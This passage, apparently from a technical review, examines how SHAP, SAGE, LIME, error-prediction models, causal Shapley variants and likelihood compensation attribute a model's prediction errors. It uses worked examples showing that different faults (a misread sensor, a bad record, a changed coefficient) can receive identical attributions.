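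The loss scores didn't clearly reveal the fault among people who survived. The model associates higher weight with a lower risk of death, so the inflated weights moved its predictions for these people closer to the true outcome. The same corrupted input therefore raised the loss for people who died and lowered it for those who survived, as expected from the formula.

The researchers also found a shift that they had not introduced themselves. Blood lead had much higher loss scores in the later surveys than in the training data. They replaced the blood lead values of the ten people with the highest lead scores in each period, and found that lead had hurt the model's performance more in the later period. This supports their view that lead helps explain the drop in accuracy, but the sample was small, and choosing people by the scores being tested favoured this result.

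A broader test replaced inputs with a reference value one at a time, in the order of their scores, and tracked the average loss. Replacing the inputs that the loss scores marked as raising the loss reduced it, while replacing inputs by their ordinary SHAP scores did not. Replacing the inputs marked as lowering the loss raised it far more than using the ordinary scores did. The comparison favours loss scores because they use the true outcomes and ordinary scores do not. The test shows that loss scores track the model's loss, but the inputs marked as raising it were not necessarily faulty.

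DeepSHAP was about a hundred times faster than general-purpose methods in this test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee all the properties of exact Shapley values, and suggest using it for debugging and for finding leads to study more closely.

Hall (2019), in *Residual analysis for model debugging*, trained a model on credit-card customers in Taiwan and explained the log loss for its single worst prediction. The model had put the customer's risk of default at 0.8 per cent, but the customer defaulted. The latest payment amount contributed most to the loss, followed by the credit limit and an earlier payment amount. The customer had made large payments and had a high limit and a good repayment record, all of which were reasons to expect repayment.

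For a customer who defaults, the log loss is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of default. This loss depends on the customer only through p, so the loss scores explain why p was low. The scores are consistent with both of Hall's possible conclusions, that the model relies too much on repayment status or that it needs additional inputs.

### Averaging loss scores with SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance), the whole-data-set method mentioned earlier, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. They define the value of a coalition S as

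v(S) = (average loss of the average prediction) − (average loss when the model knows only S),

where the model's prediction from S is its expected output given those inputs. SAGE therefore averages predictions before it computes the loss. Sarpong and Commey print a version of the formula that appears to average the losses instead. Covert and colleagues also reverse the sign, so a positive score means that the input lowers the loss.

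Suppose again that the outcomes in the running example are the model's predictions plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. Always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 50, and the full model gives 25. SAGE divides the improvement of 25 into 16 for input 1 and 9 for input 2. Computing the loss before averaging over the missing inputs would double both numbers, because it also counts the spread in predictions that SAGE leaves out.

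Covert and colleagues prove that each SAGE score is the average of the input's loss scores for individual cases, with the sign reversed. Their sampling method estimates the SAGE scores with 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than explaining every case and averaging. They also show that, with conditional averaging and either squared error or log loss, no score can be negative if the model predicts as well as its inputs allow. The software uses marginal averaging because it is easier, so a negative score can come from that approximation as well as from a model that predicts worse than its inputs allow.

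SAGE can find a corrupted input when the analyst has clean data to compare against. Covert and colleagues trained a model on a Portuguese bank's marketing data and corrupted one input in each of three test sets, either by shifting the month by one or by recording the length of phone calls in seconds or hours instead of minutes. The model's accuracy fell each time, and comparing the SAGE scores with those from the clean validation data made the corrupted input stand out. This is good evidence for using SAGE to monitor a model whose data may change format. It is weaker evidence that SAGE can explain a single bad prediction, because an input that usually helps can have a good average score and still cause a few errors.

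A score's sign matters when an analyst uses such averages to decide which inputs to drop. Hall averaged the absolute values of the loss scores, found three inputs that mattered more to the loss than to the predictions, and suggested that the model could be retrained without them. An input that greatly lowers the loss also has a large absolute score, so removing these three might make the model worse. Sarpong and Commey warn more generally against using global Shapley scores to select inputs, and cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good selection.

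### Training a second model on the errors

An analyst can also collect many errors, train a second model g(x) to predict their size, and run SHAP on g instead of on the loss. The errors should come from cases outside the first model's training data, since a flexible model can fit that data too closely. SHAP then divides the difference between the predicted error for a case and the average predicted error among the features.

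This approach trains g on observed outcomes but explains a new case without using that case's outcome, so the scores are again deviation-agnostic. If the errors in the running example are pure noise with a standard deviation of 5, the best prediction of the squared error is 25 for every case, and SHAP gives both inputs a score of zero. This is sensible, because nothing in the inputs could have predicted the error.

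When g does find a pattern, the pattern can have several sources. The expected squared error at given inputs is the square of the model's systematic error plus the natural variance of the outcome. An input that marks unpredictable cases can therefore get the same score as an input that the model handles badly. An input can also be a proxy for an unmeasured variable.

For example, a chemical plant might use a model to predict the yield of each run. The model is off by 2 kg when the raw material is pure and by 10 kg when it is impure, but nobody records purity. A quarter of the runs take place at night. One supplier delivers in the evening, so half of the night runs use impure material, compared with a tenth of the day runs. The shift itself has no effect on the errors.

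If the shift is the only input to g, the best prediction of the error is 6 kg at night and 2.8 kg by day, with an average of 3.6 kg. SHAP gives the shift these scores:

| Run | Actual error (kg) | Predicted error (kg) | Score for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, impure | 10 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Night, pure | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Day, impure | 10 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Day, pure | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 |

The explanation attributes higher error to the night shift even for runs that went well, and lower error to the day shift even for runs that went badly. Moving all the night runs to the daytime with the same material would leave every error unchanged. More data would not help, because the predictions are already the best possible from the shift alone.

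Measuring purity and adding it to g's inputs would solve the problem under marginal averaging. For an impure night run, purity would then get a score of 6.4 and the shift would get zero. With conditional averaging, the shift would still get 1.2 and purity 5.2, because the shift gives some information about purity.

Even though the shift is not what needs fixing, the original g is still useful. It correctly shows that errors are more than twice as large at night, so the plant could allow a wider margin on night runs. The plant could also test the raw material for night runs only, which would catch 62.5 per cent of the impure runs by testing a quarter of all runs.

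A second model can also appear to find patterns that the first model missed when there are none. Hall split the credit-card customers into those who defaulted and those who did not, and trained a small decision tree to predict the log losses in each group. Both trees explained about 89 per cent of the variance, which Hall reads as a sign that the first model missed strong patterns. But within either group, the log loss depends only on the first model's predicted probability, which is a function of the inputs. A tree could therefore learn to predict the loss from the inputs even if the first model had missed no patterns.

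The rules from such trees can mislead too. Among customers who did not default, the highest losses were for those who were at least two months behind on their payments and met some further conditions. Hall suggests treating these conditions as a sign that the model is likely to be wrong. But the model predicted default for every test customer who was exactly two months behind, and 71 per cent of them did default. The training data for a tree built only on non-defaulters leaves out the cases in which that prediction was right. Training one model on both groups would avoid the problem.

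### Error models in the geosciences

Earth scientists have used second models to study the errors of physical models. In *Using an Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Characterize Earth System Model Errors*, Silva, Hardin and Keller (2022) trained boosted decision trees to predict the errors NASA's GEOS model makes about the occurrence of lightning, and explained the trees with SHAP. The errors were strongly related to convection, the rising air that produces storms, and to characteristics of the land surface. The researchers describe their aim as a step towards understanding why the errors could be predicted. Model developers can use the result to decide which processes to examine first.

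In *Learning from mistakes*, Feigl, Roesky and colleagues (2022) went further and tested a remedy for correlated inputs. They used a physical model to simulate the water temperature of a mountain stream in the Canadian Rockies, and trained a second model to predict its errors from weather and streamflow measurements. Many of these measurements were highly correlated, so the researchers converted them into uncorrelated combinations before training, then translated the SHAP scores back to the original measurements. The translated scores no longer sum to the predicted error. The researchers then grouped errors with similar scores into three clusters.

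In one cluster, the physical model underestimated the temperature on sunny afternoons, and sunlight and air temperature were among the inputs with large scores. The researchers suspected that the physical model assumed too much afternoon shade, not that those measurements were wrong. They knew from fieldwork that the sun shone along the stream at about 14:30. The error model had no input for shade that varied with the time of day, so SHAP could not have given it a score. The researchers also suspected that the physical model underestimated the heat radiated by vegetation, because it used air temperature in place of canopy temperature.

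To test these ideas, Feigl and colleagues reduced the afternoon shade and used the measured canopy temperature. The typical error (root mean squared) fell from 0.378°C to 0.348°C. Subtracting the second model's predicted errors had reduced it to 0.145°C, so the physical changes achieved about an eighth of that improvement. The comparison somewhat favours the second model, because the researchers did not calibrate the physical changes and the 0.145°C figure includes data used to train the second model. On test data, the second model's own typical error was 0.222°C, and those test points were scattered among training points in a record taken every 15 minutes. Still, the second model predicted the errors much better than the changes based on its explanation corrected them.

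Even if the second model predicts the error accurately, its explanations may still be wrong. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a simple chaotic system with known equations, so they could calculate the correct explanations. The network's explanations were sometimes furthest from the physics where its forecasts were best. They studied predictions rather than errors, but the same could happen with a network trained to predict errors.

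Experiments that change the forecast offer another kind of evidence. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) recommends combining measures of how sensitive the error is with relaxation experiments, in which researchers pull part of a forecast towards what actually happened and see how much the rest improves.

The choice of inputs can make an error model more informative. Climate models tend to let too much sunlight through the clouds over the Southern Ocean. Fiddes, Mallet and colleagues (2024), in *A machine learning approach for evaluating Southern Ocean cloud radiative biases*, predicted this error in an Australian model from its errors in seven cloud properties, such as the amount of liquid water. Their second model explained 54 to 55 per cent of the variance in unseen summers, compared with 42 to 43 per cent for a linear regression. Liquid water had the largest SHAP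 scores. Clouds that hold more liquid water reflect more sunlight, so this ranking has a known physical mechanism behind it.

Fiddes and colleagues warn that "strong feature importance does not provide a causal relationship", and they list factors that might account for the remaining variance, including sea surface temperature and the airborne particles on which ice forms. SHAP also leaves part of the second model's predicted error unexplained, because its scores explain only departures from the average prediction of 12.4 watts per square metre. The scores help to show why the error is larger in some places and on some days, but they do not divide the average itself among the cloud properties.

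## Different causes of an error that receive the same attribution

A faulty sensor, a mistake in the records and an out-of-date model can all produce the same prediction error. LIME and SHAP scores cannot be used to distinguish these causes. They are calculated only from the model, the recorded inputs, sometimes the observed value, and either altered copies of the case or background data. If all of these are the same in two situations, the scores are also the same, apart from random variation in sampling. If the two situations have different causes, the scores can identify the correct cause in at most one of them.

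Different causes of an error can receive the same attribution whether the analyst explains the prediction, the signed error or the loss. A second model trained on past errors has the same limit, because it receives only the recorded inputs for a new case. Likelihood compensation, which searches for a change to the inputs that would remove the error, also has this limit.

### Five causes of one error

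In the running example, the model is f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, the recorded input is (1, 3), the prediction is 5 and the observed value is 10. Suppose that the outcome has always followed the model's equation exactly, until something goes wrong in this case. Any of five faults could explain the numbers:

| What went wrong | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 2 read 3, but the true value was 8 | 2 × 1 + 8 = 10 | Recalibrate or replace sensor 2 |
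| Sensor 1 read 1, but the true value was 3.5 | 2 × 3.5 + 3 = 10 | Recalibrate or replace sensor 1 |
| The outcome was 5, but someone recorded 10 | 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 | Correct the record |
| An unmeasured factor added 5 to the outcome | 2 × 1 + 3 + 5 = 10 | Find the factor, then remove it or add it to the model |
| The coefficient of x₂ has risen from 1 to 8/3 | 2 × 1 + (8/3) × 3 = 10 | Retrain the model on recent data |

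Whichever fault occurred, LIME's slopes are 2 and 1, the SHAP scores for the prediction are 2 and 3, and the SHAP scores for the squared error are −46 and −54. An engineer who trusts the SHAP scores for the prediction would therefore replace sensor 2 even if sensor 1 had failed, and one who trusts LIME's slopes would replace sensor 1 even if sensor 2 had failed.

LIME and SHAP score only the model's inputs, so they cannot score the other three causes, which lie in the outcome record, a factor that nobody measured, or the model's equation. Idé and colleagues make the related point that LIME in effect assumes the model is always right. The large SHAP score for input 2 does not show that its coefficient has changed. Input 2 would get the same score if the coefficient of input 1 had risen from 2 to 7 instead, since 7 × 1 + 3 is also 10.

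The wrong repair can introduce new errors. If the true outcome was 5, the model was right, and changing input 1 to 3.5 would only make the prediction match an incorrect record. If sensor 2 failed and the analyst retrains the model on its readings, the new model will learn from faulty data.

Idé and colleagues point out that an analyst who can see neither the model's internals nor its training data will find it hard to tell a poor model from an unusual case. In this example, even full access would not identify the cause of the error. The model's coefficients are 2 and 1 under all five causes, and the old training data would show only that those coefficients used to be correct.

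Different people may be responsible for the five repairs. Idé and Abe describe buildings in which separate vendors supply the heating and ventilation, the sensors and the data management, and the owner may know little about how the prediction model works. They expect users to combine attribution scores with their own knowledge of the system. That is sensible, but users may then identify the cause from what they already know, such as a recent calibration report, rather than from the scores.

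The background data help a little. Their standard deviations are 2 for input 1 and 3 for input 2, so a true value of 3.5 for input 1 would be less unusual than a true value of 8 for input 2. To turn this comparison into a probability, the analyst would also need to know how often each sensor fails and by how much. Neither LIME nor SHAP uses that information.

Later cases help more if the fault persists. With the changed coefficient, the residual is five-thirds of x₂, so it would be −5 when x₂ = −3. The other four faults could each produce a constant residual of 5. For example, sensor 2 might always read 5 too low, or sensor 1 might always read 2.5 too low. The average readings would then show which sensor is faulty, because they would drop from 0 to −5 for sensor 2 or to −2.5 for sensor 1. A meter that always records the outcome 5 too high would still produce the same data as an unmeasured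 factor that always adds 5. To separate those two, somebody has to measure the outcome independently.

### Whether the scores are "based on correlation"

In *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) compare their own causal method with five others: LIME, expected integrated gradients, the z-score, likelihood compensation and a probabilistic successor to likelihood compensation. They say these five define the root cause by the "correlation" between the prediction error and the inputs.

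The attribution scores do not measure how strongly each input is correlated with the error. Suppose outcomes in the running example vary around the predictions with independent random noise. The errors then have no correlation with either input, yet LIME's slopes are still 2 and 1 and the SHAP scores are still 2 and 3. Any linear model fitted by ordinary least squares with an intercept has errors that are uncorrelated with its inputs in the training data. LIME, expected integrated gradients and the z-score cannot measure a relationship with the error because their scores ignore the observed value. Likelihood compensation and its successor use the observed value, but they search for a change to the inputs and do not calculate a correlation.

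*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) says that attribution methods mainly focus on how a model's inputs correlate with its outputs. This does not fit marginal SHAP. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two inputs are always equal and the model uses only one of them. The unused input is perfectly correlated with the output, but marginal SHAP gives it a score of zero. Conditional SHAP gives it half the credit, so the claim fits conditional SHAP better.

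An attribution is better understood as a description of what the model has learned. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, simulates 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trains a model to predict who will renew. The SHAP scores associate reporting more bugs with a higher chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one slightly reduces it. Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew more often, but the model has no measurement of need.

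The model also predicted more renewals when advertising spending was higher, although advertising had no effect on renewal. Advertising spending depended on how much customers used the product and how recently it had been upgraded, which both affected renewal, so the model could use spending as a summary of the two. SHAP's estimate of the economy's effect was about right because the economy was unrelated to the other inputs and to anything unmeasured. In all these cases, SHAP described what the model had learned, and the data determined whether that was also true of the customers.

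### Causes of the prediction and causes of the outcome

Sarpong and Commey call most attributions associational, but they also say that marginal averaging "corresponds to a hard intervention". Both can be true if the intervention is on the model and the association is in the world. Janzing and colleagues also limit their causal argument to the algorithm's output, which they describe as "not a property of the external world".

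The distinction between an object's real attributes and the numbers fed into the algorithm matters when a sensor misreads. If sensor 2 failed in the running example, the real attribute is 8 and the input is 3. Changing the input to 8 raises the prediction from 5 to 10 but doesn't affect the plant, so the outcome stays at 10.

Changing a variable in the plant is a different intervention from changing it in the model's input. If the coefficient of x₂ in the plant has risen to 8/3, increasing the real x₂ by 1 raises the outcome by 8/3 but the prediction by only 1. Marginal SHAP correctly describes the effect on the prediction. The effect on the outcome can't be determined from the model, because the model still has the old coefficient.

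Knowing what caused a prediction can still help diagnose an error. Suppose the subscription company starts asking every customer to report bugs. Reports rise but renewals do not, so the model begins to overestimate renewals. SHAP would show that bug reports are pushing the predictions up, which is a good place to start looking, but not that reports no longer indicate how much a customer needs the product because the company now asks everyone for them.

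Khademi and Honavar's own method does not solve this problem. It treats each input in turn as if it were a medical treatment and estimates its average effect on the model's output, adjusting for the other inputs. This explains the model causally but does not take the observed outcome into account.

### The proximate cause and the root cause

In the cooling system described earlier, a valve sets the flow of coolant and the flow sets the temperature of a machine. Suppose the valve is normally open at 6, which gives a flow of 6 and a temperature of 80 − 3 × 6 = 62. One day the temperature is 74, and a model that reads only the temperature makes a large error. The valve may have stuck at 2, a blocked pipe may have cut the flow to 2 while the valve stayed at 6, or a fault in the machine may have added 12 degrees while the flow stayed normal. LIME and SHAP give the temperature the same score in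 all three cases.

Adding the valve position and the flow as inputs may not change this. If the temperature alone is enough to predict the outcome, a well-trained model's output may not depend on the other two readings, and marginal SHAP then gives them zero attribution. Someone who knows the equations can still use the readings to tell the three faults apart, and root-cause scores based on noise terms use them in this way.

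Yokoyama and colleagues built a similar chain to test their method. In their simulation, variables X₁ and X₃ drive X₂, which in turn drives the outcome Y. Apart from time lags, the equations are

X₂ = 3.8X₁ + 0.8X₃ + noise
Y = 3.8X₂ + noise.

Yokoyama and colleagues added 20 to X₁, let the disturbance pass through the system, and used each method to explain the resulting prediction error. None of the five comparison methods typically gave X₁ the largest score, and most gave the largest score to X₂. They explain that X₂ alone is enough to predict Y, so it is the most important variable for the prediction even though the disturbance began at X₁.

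They count X₂ as the wrong answer, and it is wrong for someone who has to repair the system. But their equations also imply that the disturbance at X₁ was not enough to cause a large error. The noise in Y ranges from 0 to 1, so a model that had learned the equation for Y and received the disturbed X₂ as input would have been off by at most 0.5. Under normal conditions X₂ never exceeds 24, and the disturbance adds 76 to it. A model trained on normal data can easily fail on values so far outside its training range.

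A plant engineer should therefore look at X₁, while a model developer has good reason to look at X₂. The developer might add more extreme cases to the training data or add a warning for when X₂ leaves its usual range. Neither step would prevent another disturbance at X₁, and fixing the cause of the disturbance would not improve the model's predictions for large values of X₂.

### Defects of SHAP that carry over to errors

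SHAP also has critics who object to it as an explanation of predictions. Because the signed error gets the same scores as the prediction, any defect in those scores carries over. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, discuss models in which SHAP gives no credit to the only input that matters. One of their examples has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely:

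| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When input 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever input 2 is. But in the case (1, 1), learning input 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after input 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so SHAP gives input 1 a score of 0 and input 2 a score of 0.25.

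If the observed value is 1.5, the model has missed by 0.5. If input 1 was misread and was really 0, the correct input would have given a prediction of exactly 1.5. Misreading input 2 alone could not have caused the error, because the output would be 1 either way. SHAP therefore gives zero to input 1, the only input that could be at fault. Explaining the squared error instead does not solve the problem. If SHAP averages the losses, the scores are −0.375 for input 1 and −0.5 for input 2, so SHAP credits both inputs with reducing the loss.

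The zero can fairly be called correct, since a SHAP score is an average change in the expected output and the changes here average to zero. But that doesn't help an engineer who checks the inputs in order of their scores.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) addresses another possible objection, that such examples are artificial. It uses models whose inputs and outputs vary continuously, including one whose output can never change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. SHAP still gives zero to the input that matters. The problem therefore does not depend on jumps or on a small number of possible outputs, though these examples do not show how often it occurs in models trained on real data.

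Both papers propose a repair called nuSHAP. It keeps the Shapley formula but gives a coalition a value of 1 if its inputs guarantee the prediction, or something close to it, and 0 otherwise. In the example above, this gives input 1 a score of 1 and input 2 a score of 0. For large models, the software checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a data set of iris flowers to about zero on images of handwritten digits, so the choice of definition matters a great deal. Low overlap is evidence against SHAP only for those who already accept that an explanation should identify the inputs that guarantee a prediction.

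nuSHAP does not use the observed value, so it gives the same scores in the four-row example whether that value is 1 or 1.5. In the running example, neither input alone guarantees a prediction close to 5, so each input gets a score of one half under all five causes of the error.

### Adding causal knowledge to Shapley values

Other fixes account for causal relations among the inputs. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) disagree with the distinction Janzing and colleagues draw between the model's inputs and the real attributes. They define the value of a coalition as the expected prediction after an intervention that sets its attributes in the world, which also changes any attributes they affect. Causal Shapley values therefore include an input's indirect effects through other inputs, while marginal SHAP captures only its direct effect on the prediction.

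Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that produce the same data. Suppose that both inputs average 0, that input 2 is on average half of input 1, and that the model is f(x) = 2x₂. For the case (4, 3), the prediction is 6 and their formulas give these scores for inputs 1 and 2:

| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 causes input 2 | 0, 6 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
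| Input 2 causes input 1 | 0, 6 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 |
| An unmeasured variable causes both | 0, 6 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Each causes the other | 0, 6 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |

Only the causal scores depend on the structure. When input 1 causes input 2, an asymmetric version that always sets causes before their effects gives 4 to input 1 and 2 to input 2. Heskes and colleagues cite theories that people tend to blame the root cause in a chain of events, and this version likewise gives the root cause the larger score. They also warn that drawing an arrow between two inputs can change this version's scores even if the arrow represents no effect.

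Their example of the first structure is a model that is given the season and the temperature and predicts bike rentals. If the model uses only the temperature, marginal SHAP gives the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C. Causal Shapley values differ between the two days because they account for 13°C being cool for autumn and warm for winter.

This better explains why the model made its prediction, but it still explains only the prediction. The scores in each cell of the table sum to 6, the prediction minus the average prediction, whether the observed value is 6 or 60. As with ordinary SHAP, explaining the signed error instead would leave the scores unchanged. If rentals on the winter day fell short because the bike station was closed, the scores would be the same as on an otherwise identical day when it was open.

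In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid needing a known causal graph. They estimate the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes links that statistical tests do not support, and works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each effect. Causal SHAP multiplies each input's Shapley value by that input's share of the total causal effect on the target, then rescales the results so that they sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

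The weighting reduces the scores of inputs that are merely correlated with the target, as Ng and colleagues intended, but this can be a disadvantage for diagnosing errors. Suppose that the outcome in the running example depends only on input 1, through y = 2x₁, and that the model wrongly adds x₂. For the input (1, 3), the outcome is 2 and the prediction is 5, so the whole error comes from the model's use of input 2. Even with a correct causal graph, Causal SHAP gives input 2 a score of 0 because it has no effect on the outcome. After rescaling, input 1 gets all 5 points, although it added only 2 to the prediction. Ordinary SHAP gives inputs 1 and 2 scores of 2 and 3, which at least show that the model uses input 2.

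To explain the error itself, a causal method has to include the outcome. Yokoyama and colleagues add the observed outcome and the prediction error to the causal graph, so their method can attribute an error to either of these as well as to the inputs. It could therefore attribute an error to the outcome when no input is at fault. It still would not distinguish the five causes in the running example, because with the recorded input (1, 3) and the old equation, the outcome is 5 higher than expected in every case, including the two in which a sensor failed.

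## Searching for input values that would remove the error

An analyst can also look for input values that would make the model predict the observed value. Each input's score is then the change it would need. In the running example, the model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ predicts 5 from the inputs (1, 3), but the observed value is 10. Infinitely many changes to the inputs would add 5 to the prediction and remove the error, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

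### Likelihood compensation

Idé and colleagues choose the change δ that minimises

[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) Σ δᵢ² + ν Σ |δᵢ|.

The first term is small when the prediction from the changed inputs is close to y. Apart from a constant, it is the negative log-likelihood of y under a normal distribution centred on that prediction, which is why Idé and colleagues call the method likelihood compensation. The second term, the l2 penalty, keeps the changes small. The third, the l1 penalty, sets the weakest changes to exactly zero. They use both penalties because an l1 penalty alone tends to pick one of several correlated inputs at random.

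The quantity σ is the model's typical error near the case. The method needs no training data because it estimates σ from other test cases, giving more weight to similar ones.

1. Rescale the inputs to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and start with δ close to zero.
2. Estimate the model's slope for each input at x + δ by running the model on slightly altered copies.
3. Multiply δ by 1 − κλ, where κ is the step size, then add κ × slope × (y − f(x + δ)) / σ² for each input.
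4. Move each component of δ towards zero by κν, and set it to zero if it was smaller than that.
5. Repeat until δ stops changing.

With weak penalties, the search stops when the error reaches zero or the surface is flat. On the cosine surface described earlier, the search changes x₁ by −1/6 at point A, where the prediction was too low, and by +1/6 at point B, where it was too high. It leaves x₁ unchanged at point C, where the prediction was correct, and never changes x₂. If the observed value had been 3, which is higher than any point on the surface, the search would climb to the nearest peak, at x₁ = 0, and stop with an error of 1.

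### Which sensor the method blames

In the running example, one standard deviation of input 1 is 2 units and adds 4 to the prediction. One standard deviation of input 2 is 3 units and adds 3. When the penalties are so weak that the search removes the whole error, the answer depends on which penalty it uses and on the units:

| Penalty | Change to input 1 | Change to input 2 | Corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
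| l2, standardised inputs | 1.6 (0.8 standard deviations) | 1.8 (0.6 standard deviations) | (2.6, 4.8) |
| l2, original units | 2 | 1 | (3, 4) |
| l1, either scale | 2.5 (1.25 standard deviations) | 0 | (3.5, 3) |

All three corrections give a prediction of exactly 10. The l1 penalty puts the whole change on input 1 because changing that input by a given amount moves the prediction most. This correction is exactly right if sensor 1 failed and the true value of input 1 was 3.5. If sensor 2 failed and the true value of input 2 was 8, the change is on the wrong input, and the l2 penalty on standardised inputs also gives the wrong sensor the larger score. The search uses the same numbers in both cases, so no choice of penalty can show which sensor failed.

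The method also proposes new input values when both sensors are working but someone recorded the outcome, y, wrongly. Idé and Abe argue that ordinary noise in y is not a problem, because σ allows for it, but that a gross error in y would make the task "ill-posed to any attribution methods".

In practice the penalties are large enough that part of the error usually remains. Suppose σ is 5 in the running example and the analyst uses λ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, the settings from one of Idé and Abe's housing experiments. The changes shrink to 0.48 and 0.31 standard deviations, and the prediction rises from 5 to only 7.9.

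For a linear model, likelihood compensation ranks the inputs in the same order as LIME does when fitted to the same standardised inputs without a penalty. The l2 penalty makes each change proportional to the residual times the input's slope, and the l1 penalty then subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, so the inputs keep the order of their slopes. The observed value determines the signs of the scores, their overall size and how many are zero, but not their ranking. On a curved model, the ranking can also depend on the observed value, because the search may move to a place where the slopes are different.

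### Housing prices and diabetes

Idé and Abe tried the method on three public data sets. They trained a random forest on house prices in Boston, boosted trees on house prices in California, and a neural network on the progression of diabetes. Each time, they held out a fifth of the data and explained the cases with the least likely outcomes.

For the worst outlier in the Boston data, likelihood compensation gave the average number of rooms a negative score, meaning that the homes had too many rooms for their price. LIME gave rooms a positive score, because prices generally rise with the number of rooms. The negative score is more useful for finding out why this district was unusual. In their earlier test on the same data, Idé and colleagues also found likelihood compensation faster, at several seconds per case on a laptop, compared with about an hour for exact SHAP scores.

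The worst outlier in the California data had unusually large households and low incomes. A z-score flagged both. Likelihood compensation, LIME and SHAP all gave household size a score of almost zero, because it has little to do with house values in these data. Likelihood compensation gave income the largest score, with a positive sign, which means that incomes were too low for homes this expensive.

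For the diabetes patient whose disease had progressed unusually little, a later version of the method gave scores of −0.81 for body-mass index and −0.55 for a blood measurement, in rescaled units. Idé and Abe conclude that the patient would have looked normal if "a little skinnier", and they call such scores actionable because they suggest how to change things for the better. They are right about what would have looked normal, but it doesn't follow that the scores are actionable. A lower body-mass index would bring the model's prediction down to an outcome that was already good, which doesn't show that losing weight would help this patient or anyone else. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), which compares counterfactuals in causal inference and explainable AI, suggests using causal models to ensure that such explanations are actionable.

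### An office building in India

The most practical test, from building management, used a commercial tool that predicted the hourly electricity use of an office building in India from twelve inputs describing the weather and the time. The researchers could not see inside the tool and did not have its training data. They first interviewed ten professionals, who most wanted to know how uncertain the forecasts were and to diagnose anomalies after the fact.

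A month of data contained two conspicuous anomalies, on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. Idé and colleagues computed one correction for each day by averaging the first term of the objective over that day's 24 hours. The strongest signal came around Thursday 19 October, from the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday. Electricity use that Thursday had looked like a weekend's. Both 2 and 19 October were national holidays, and the researchers concluded that the equipment was probably fine and that the model lacked a full calendar.

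This is a good result for the method, since LIME had shown little beyond the weekly pattern. But the error was caused by a holiday, which was not among the inputs, so the search could not identify the cause directly. The scores pointed to the closest available input, and someone had to check a calendar to find the holiday. The search also treats the day-of-week indicators as ordinary numbers, so a corrected Thursday can be partly a Saturday and partly a Sunday. This does no harm when the result is used only as a clue to the cause, but it is not a meaningful correction because no real day has those values.

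The researchers say the professionals "highly appreciated" such insights. IBM later put the method into a product. The researchers don't report how many professionals gave feedback or whether the scores helped them find the cause faster. They set the penalties to give the sparsity and scale that the experts preferred. They left SHAP and integrated gradients out of the comparison because they had neither training data nor a baseline.

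### Adding a probability distribution

A single set of corrections doesn't show how confident an analyst should be in each one. Idé and Abe's generative perturbation analysis addresses this by treating δ as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. It starts from the assumption that small changes are more likely than large ones, and it allows the amount of noise in y to vary. The most probable δ is then the one that minimises

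(η/2) Σ δᵢ² + ην Σ |δᵢ| + (a + ½) ln(1 + [y − f(x + δ)]² / (2b)).

Here η and ν set the strength of the penalties, and a and b describe the noise. The logarithm grows more slowly than a square, so a very large error affects the inputs less than it does in likelihood compensation. The two methods are otherwise similar, and Ide's (2023) reference code implements likelihood compensation as the version with normally distributed noise.

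The method gets a distribution for one input by holding the changes to the other inputs at their most probable values, trying a grid of changes to this input, and rescaling the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. The distribution tends to have a narrow peak if the input strongly affects the prediction and to be flat if it hardly does. For the worst Boston outlier, the number of rooms and the share of low-status residents stood out. BayLIME, a version of LIME that also gives distributions, produced curves of the same width for every input, because the width depends only on BayLIME's settings, not on the model.

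The distributions can make the changes look more certain than they are. Suppose that in the running example the noise in y has a standard deviation of 1, and that before the analyst looks at the error, the standardised change to each input has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With normal noise and no l1 penalty, the most probable changes are 0.77 for input 1 and 0.58 for input 2. Holding the change to input 2 at 0.58 gives the change to input 1 a standard deviation of only 0.24, so zero seems very unlikely. But if sensor 2 had failed, input 1 would need no change. When both inputs can vary together, the standard deviation for input 1 is 0.62, and zero is only 1.2 standard deviations from the peak. A narrow curve from this method is therefore weak evidence against a fault in the other sensor.

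Idé and Abe also explained the three worst California outliers together. The score for latitude had a sharp peak at a negative value, which means that homes this expensive would have looked more ordinary further south. The score describes what is unusual about these homes, given what the model has learned. It doesn't identify a correction, because the latitudes were presumably recorded correctly and the houses can't be moved.

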